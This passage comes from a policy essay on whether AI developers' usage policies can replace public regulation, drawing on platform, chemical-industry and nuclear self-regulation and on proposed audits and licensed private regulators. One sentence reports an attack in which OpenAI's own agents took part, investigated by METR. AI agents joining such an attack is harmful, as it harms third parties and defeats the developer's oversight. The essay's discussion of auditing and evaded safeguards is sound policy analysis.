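General consumer-protection law may cover some of what the AI laws leave out. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. A company that publishes a false statement about its product can break these laws even if nothing required it to make the statement. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook settled the case in 2012 by accepting an order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

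An AI developer would face the same risk if it advertised a safeguard that did not exist. If it told parents that its chatbot blocked children from seeing sexual content but had never built a filter to do so, a regulator could compare the claim with the product.

Much of a usage policy is harder to enforce this way, because it lists what customers must not do. "You may not create election disinformation" instructs the customer but does not clearly promise that the model will refuse or that the company will catch everyone who tries. Courts can also treat broad statements of principle as opinion. Partly for this reason, a federal appeals court in 2020 rejected a false advertising claim based on YouTube's statements about its commitment to free speech.

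The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, which is why Facebook received its large penalty only after violating an order. Consumer-protection law works best against specific, factual statements, such as "we review every account that generates election images", so developers have a reason to avoid future legal claims by making their policies vaguer.

### A labelling law with a narrow duty

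California's AI Transparency Act is binding but leaves the problem of identifying AI-generated media largely unsolved. It took effect in August 2026 and applies to companies whose AI image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. Each company must embed provenance data in its generator's output and offer the public a free tool for checking whether a file came from its generator.

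In October the Brennan Center tested whether chatbots could now recognise AI-made images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots did not look for the required labels.

That result does not show that the companies broke the law. The Act requires a detection tool, but the tool does not have to be the company's chatbot, and it needs to recognise only images from the company's own systems. OpenAI could comply by offering a separate web page that identifies its images, even if ChatGPT recognised neither those images nor any made with Gemini. A voter who sees a suspicious picture is unlikely to know which company's system made it, and so would have to try one tool after another.

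The detection requirement will widen on 1 January 2027, when large online platforms must start checking for provenance data and showing users what they find. This would address one of the failures that audits of Instagram and TikTok found, but it will not help with images that never carried the data or have lost it.

### Congress and the attempts to override the states

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but did not pass it. President Trump then issued an executive order that sought to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An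 executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

AI companies have often asked for a single federal standard, but not all of them want it to replace every state law. In a June 2026 proposal, Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should override state laws only on the specific subjects a federal law covers, such as testing for catastrophic risks. It also argued that Congress should leave people's other rights to sue intact.

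Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
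- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow.

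The power to block a model would be a much larger change than anything in the state laws, because the government could reject a developer's judgement that its model was safe. But none of the three proposals was close to becoming law. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, so even if the next Congress passed it immediately, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

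## Does the platform record carry over to AI developers?

The platforms' record suggests an argument against relying on AI developers' usage policies. It has four steps:

1. Platform policies often came late, missed much of what they covered, and did not last.
2. The causes were commercial incentives, definitions that the companies chose for themselves, and weak outside checks.
3. AI developers share those causes.
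4. Usage policies therefore cannot replace public regulation.

### How badly did the platforms do?

Strong evidence shows that platforms missed many violations of their rules. In the largest audit, Facebook detected about one in 20 of the undeclared ads from openly political pages, and later audits in Europe produced similar estimates. But journalists and researchers tend to test rules they suspect are failing, and successes are harder to count. For example, nobody knows how many foreign buyers gave up when Facebook began mailing codes to American addresses.

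Facebook introduced its "Paid for by" line too late for the Russian ads, but more than four years before the FEC adopted its rule for small online ads. Twitter dropped its ban on political ads, but Facebook kept its identity check. Public authorities also failed at times, as when Hungary held its 2026 election without an authority to enforce the EU's law on political ads. The record therefore shows that platforms enforced their rules poorly, but not that a public agency would have done better.

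### The case for company rules

*Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) reviews the usual arguments for self-regulation. A company knows its own products better than a regulator does, and it may be more willing to follow rules it considers reasonable. It can also act sooner. An AI developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards, for example, might adjust a classifier within days.

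A company can also easily set the same rules in many countries. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, note that governments began trying to harmonise medical device rules in 1992 and still had no common regime 20 years later. An AI developer can publish one policy for every country on the same day. Enforcing it equally is harder. Meta, for example, caught a much larger share of undeclared political ads in Ireland than in Hungary.

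Different companies can try different rules. In 2019 Facebook, Google and Twitter adopted three different policies on political ads, whereas a federal law would have imposed one policy on all three. The public learns from such experiments only if the companies release enough data to compare the results.

Companies' freedom to restrict speech is probably the hardest advantage to replace. The First Amendment prevents Congress from banning most political falsehoods, but OpenAI can refuse to make a fake photograph of ballot stuffing. Hadfield and Clark describe a public rule on refusals in China, a technical standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

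That is a good way to measure a usage policy, because it counts both false negatives and false positives. But China also requires these services to follow "core socialist values", so the state influences which political questions a chatbot may answer. Many people who distrust OpenAI's judgement about political speech would trust a government's even less. This argument applies only to lawful speech, because governments can already punish fraud and other crimes.

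### What happened in the chemical industry

Platforms alone provide weak evidence about what causes self-regulation to fail. Google and Meta both sold ads and wrote their own rules, yet Google committed to verifying all its advertisers years before Meta set a comparable target. Older industries allow a better test, because researchers can compare companies that joined a self-regulation programme with those that did not.

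The American chemical industry's main trade association created one such programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

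King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used federally required reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction, so that large factories would not look worse simply for producing more.

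Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than similar companies that stayed out. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster. In some of their estimates members improved more slowly, but this result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies.

Over the same decade, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Anyone looking only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the programme. The claim that company policies kept deepfakes out of the 2024 elections has the same weakness.

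King and Lenox suggested that poor performers could use membership as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort. They proposed that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". Their results covered only emissions, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

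Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants and estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% from the same baseline. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is unclear.

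A possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI developers may be better at preventing the theft of their models than at preventing deepfakes of people who are not their customers.

### Checks, threats and sanctions

King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but two later studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna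 and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities.

Certification may have had little effect because of what the codes required. A certifier could confirm that a company had a waste-reduction programme without asking it to emit less. An auditor checking whether an AI developer follows a vague usage policy would have the same problem.

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and improve their plants. The industry was small, its members ran similar businesses, and the institute could turn to a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its own assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

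Cusumano and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hollywood. Film producers largely ignored their trade association's guidelines in the 1920s, while legislators in 44 states introduced more than 100 bills for stricter regulation. The association wrote a tougher code in 1930 but enforced it loosely until Catholic campaigners threatened boycotts. Whether this counts as a success depends on one's view of film censorship. From a small set of such cases, Cusumano and colleagues concluded that self-regulation may work best alongside a credible threat of law.

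Whether companies keep their promises to regulate themselves seems to depend on the kind of threat they face. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, even though they had the most to improve.

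A company that makes a promise to escape a penalty may do only enough to make the threat go away, much as Meta did when it deleted the scam ads that Japanese regulators were likely to find. This is harder to do with routine inspections if the company cannot predict what the inspectors will examine.

This research supports part of the argument's explanation for the platforms' failures, since incentives and weak sanctions clearly matter. But adding an outside check does not fix the problem by itself. Researchers used Facebook's archive to document repeat offenders in detail, and Facebook still let many of them keep advertising.

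### Do AI developers share the causes?

AI developers write their own definitions, just as platforms did. OpenAI, for example, decides what counts as "scaled" campaign messaging. Developers' commercial incentives also resemble those of platforms, though less closely.

The main similarity between platforms and AI developers is competition. Suppose a safeguard annoys 5% of customers enough that they would switch to another developer. A company that adopts it alone loses those customers, but they have no reason to switch if every company adopts it. Each company might therefore accept the safeguard if the others did too, but refuse to go first. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its commitment to pause development on its own.

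But developers may profit less from misuse than Meta did from scam ads. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and generates thousands of fake pictures uses more computing power without paying more, so banning them could save the developer money. Developers have less incentive to ban business customers who pay for each request, because a spammer's requests bring in revenue like anyone else's.

Outside checks are weak. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average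 was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, not that the company had broken its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. But the White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, so the public could not tell whether a company that kept quiet had good security.

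Some outsiders do test models directly. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), only a few developers take part, they do so voluntarily, and the assessors mostly get the same access as the public and depend on the companies' goodwill. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives an example. The research group METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, an attack that involved OpenAI's own agents and is named after a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free credits, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Few independent groups could afford to repeat the investigation without such help, though this doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

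There are few leading AI developers, so they resemble nuclear operators more than chemical companies and should find it easier to agree on rules. But no American regulator has power over them comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut a plant.

Self-regulation can also reduce the public pressure that makes it work. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. Together with the earlier result on emissions, this suggests that an industry can protect its reputation without its members reducing pollution faster than other companies.

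Researchers interviewed by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) tested how self-regulation affects support for environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They varied how many companies took part and how much recycled plastic each promised to use. The number of companies affected support more than the strictness of the promise did. If people think about AI the same way, a weak pledge from every developer could do more to prevent a law than a strict policy from one developer.

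### Where AI developers differ

Platforms mostly sort and distribute material that other people made, but an AI developer can change what its model can or will produce. This control strengthens the case for company rules, because a regulator can order a change but usually needs the developer to carry it out. It also makes the developer more responsible for failures. Grok itself produced the sexualised images that xAI's policy was meant to prevent, whereas Facebook did not make the Pelosi video.

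A developer's enforcement is much harder to check because users' requests are private. Edelson and her colleagues could study Facebook's failures because political ads were public, but publishing everyone's ChatGPT conversations would seriously violate their privacy. The developer can see every request, which helps it catch misuse, but outsiders cannot count how often people get past its safeguards. This is a reason to require developers by law to report such figures and let an independent body verify them.

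General-purpose models make both company rules and laws harder to write. Platforms struggled to define even a political ad, and people use the same AI model for homework, chemistry and campaign speeches. Hadfield and Clark point out that developers cannot test a model for every use customers may find. A legislature could not list every use either, but it could set limits in areas it already regulates, such as elections and medicine, and leave developers to deal with new kinds of misuse as they appear.

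When the government is a customer, both it and the developer have a conflict of interest. A developer may weaken its rules to win a contract, and officials may punish one that refuses, as Anthropic found when it kept its limits on military use. An agency that wants unrestricted access to a model is also poorly suited to decide how the model should be restricted. These conflicts weaken the case for relying on either company policies or executive-branch rules. A statute that courts can enforce would offer better protection, though a legislature can be slow to pass one.

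Irreversible harm is the strongest reason for AI developers not to repeat the platforms' approach. Facebook tightened its checks on political advertisers mostly after public failures. Waiting for a failure before tightening the rules would be unacceptable for a model that could help someone release a dangerous pathogen. Stolen model weights are also hard to recover, because the thief can copy them.

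This supports legal requirements that apply before release, but it also supports voluntary action by developers in the meantime, since legislatures often act only after a disaster. Lawmakers who act before a disaster must rely on forecasts, and a mistaken forecast could block useful research. The same precautions would be excessive for much of what usage policies cover, such as spam and misleading campaign images, because these are closer to the harms that platforms handled.

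### Legally required audits

The argument's conclusion is strongest for severe harms, where a company's promise to do better next time means little. The conclusion doesn't imply that regulation should replace usage policies, or that any regulation is better than none. When the EU tightened its rules on political ads, Google and Meta stopped running them there, and Google closed its archive. Several arrangements would keep company rules while giving outsiders some power over them.

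Illinois law will require audits of large developers' safety frameworks from 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving auditors access comparable to that of a company's trusted engineers, and ensuring that auditors keep their access and funding whatever they find.

The main objection is that auditors may certify that a company has followed a weak policy, as may have happened with Responsible Care. A law could require auditors to measure results as well as procedures. For a usage policy, they could count the violations in a random sample of conversations that the developer's classifiers had let through, then estimate the miss rate, which outsiders cannot now calculate. Finding rare violations would require a very large sample or a more targeted search.

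### Researcher access protected by law

A law could also give independent researchers a right to data and stop companies from suing them or closing their accounts for testing safeguards in good faith. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the government required factories to report their emissions whether or not they had joined. They noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Researchers who later audited Meta similarly relied on the EU's ad archives.

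AI developers could publish standard counts of blocked requests, suspended accounts and successful appeals without revealing any conversations. But researchers would need to examine real conversations to estimate how much misuse a developer missed, and the main objection to that is privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their work, and removing a name may not hide who wrote a message. A developer could let approved researchers run their analysis on its servers and take away only the totals, but the researchers would then be checking the developer's work on equipment it controls.

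Someone would also have to decide who counts as a researcher. If the rules were too loose, people could claim to be testing a model while trying to misuse it. If the company decided, it could exclude its critics, so an independent body would be better.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose a larger change called regulatory markets, in which AI companies would have to buy regulatory services. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while companies lack the democratic authority to decide what those rules should achieve. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the buyers.

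Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every AI developer must hire one of these regulators, which writes the detailed requirements, tests the developer's models and can impose penalties. Developers may switch regulators for a cheaper or more efficient service, but the government audits the results and can revoke the licence of any regulator that lowers its standards to win customers.

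Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which developers of the most capable models must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would grant a licence only if the company's tests justified "high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to help make certain toxins. Testing companies would then have a commercial reason to invent better tests.

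Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers may not provide enough business for competing regulators. They also acknowledge that a private regulator might help its clients cheat, and that the threat of losing its licence deters this only if the government can detect the cheating and is willing to act. The EU and the states that have passed AI laws would therefore still need their own technical experts.

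The risk of rare disasters is also hard to measure. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 each year, while a careless one lets it rise to two in 1,000. After ten years, the good regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 98% chance. The government could not tell them apart by their results, so it would have to judge the quality of their tests.

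The proposal may suit ordinary usage policies better. A government could set a maximum rate at which image generators produce sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, then measure the actual rate with test requests, as Reuters did with Grok. It would still need to choose the measure carefully. Meta's Variance Reduction System met its targets for housing ads, but those targets did not stop it from showing some ads to fewer people in every group.

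California has adopted a related idea in SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Next Web reports that the state must certify independent organisations to test advanced models by January 2028. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described the original idea as voluntary certification of companies against a higher standard of care in return for some legal protection. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. This reward might persuade more developers to accept outside testing than an appeal to responsibility would. But if the certifier were careless,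 a person injured by an unsafe model could find it harder to win compensation from its developer.
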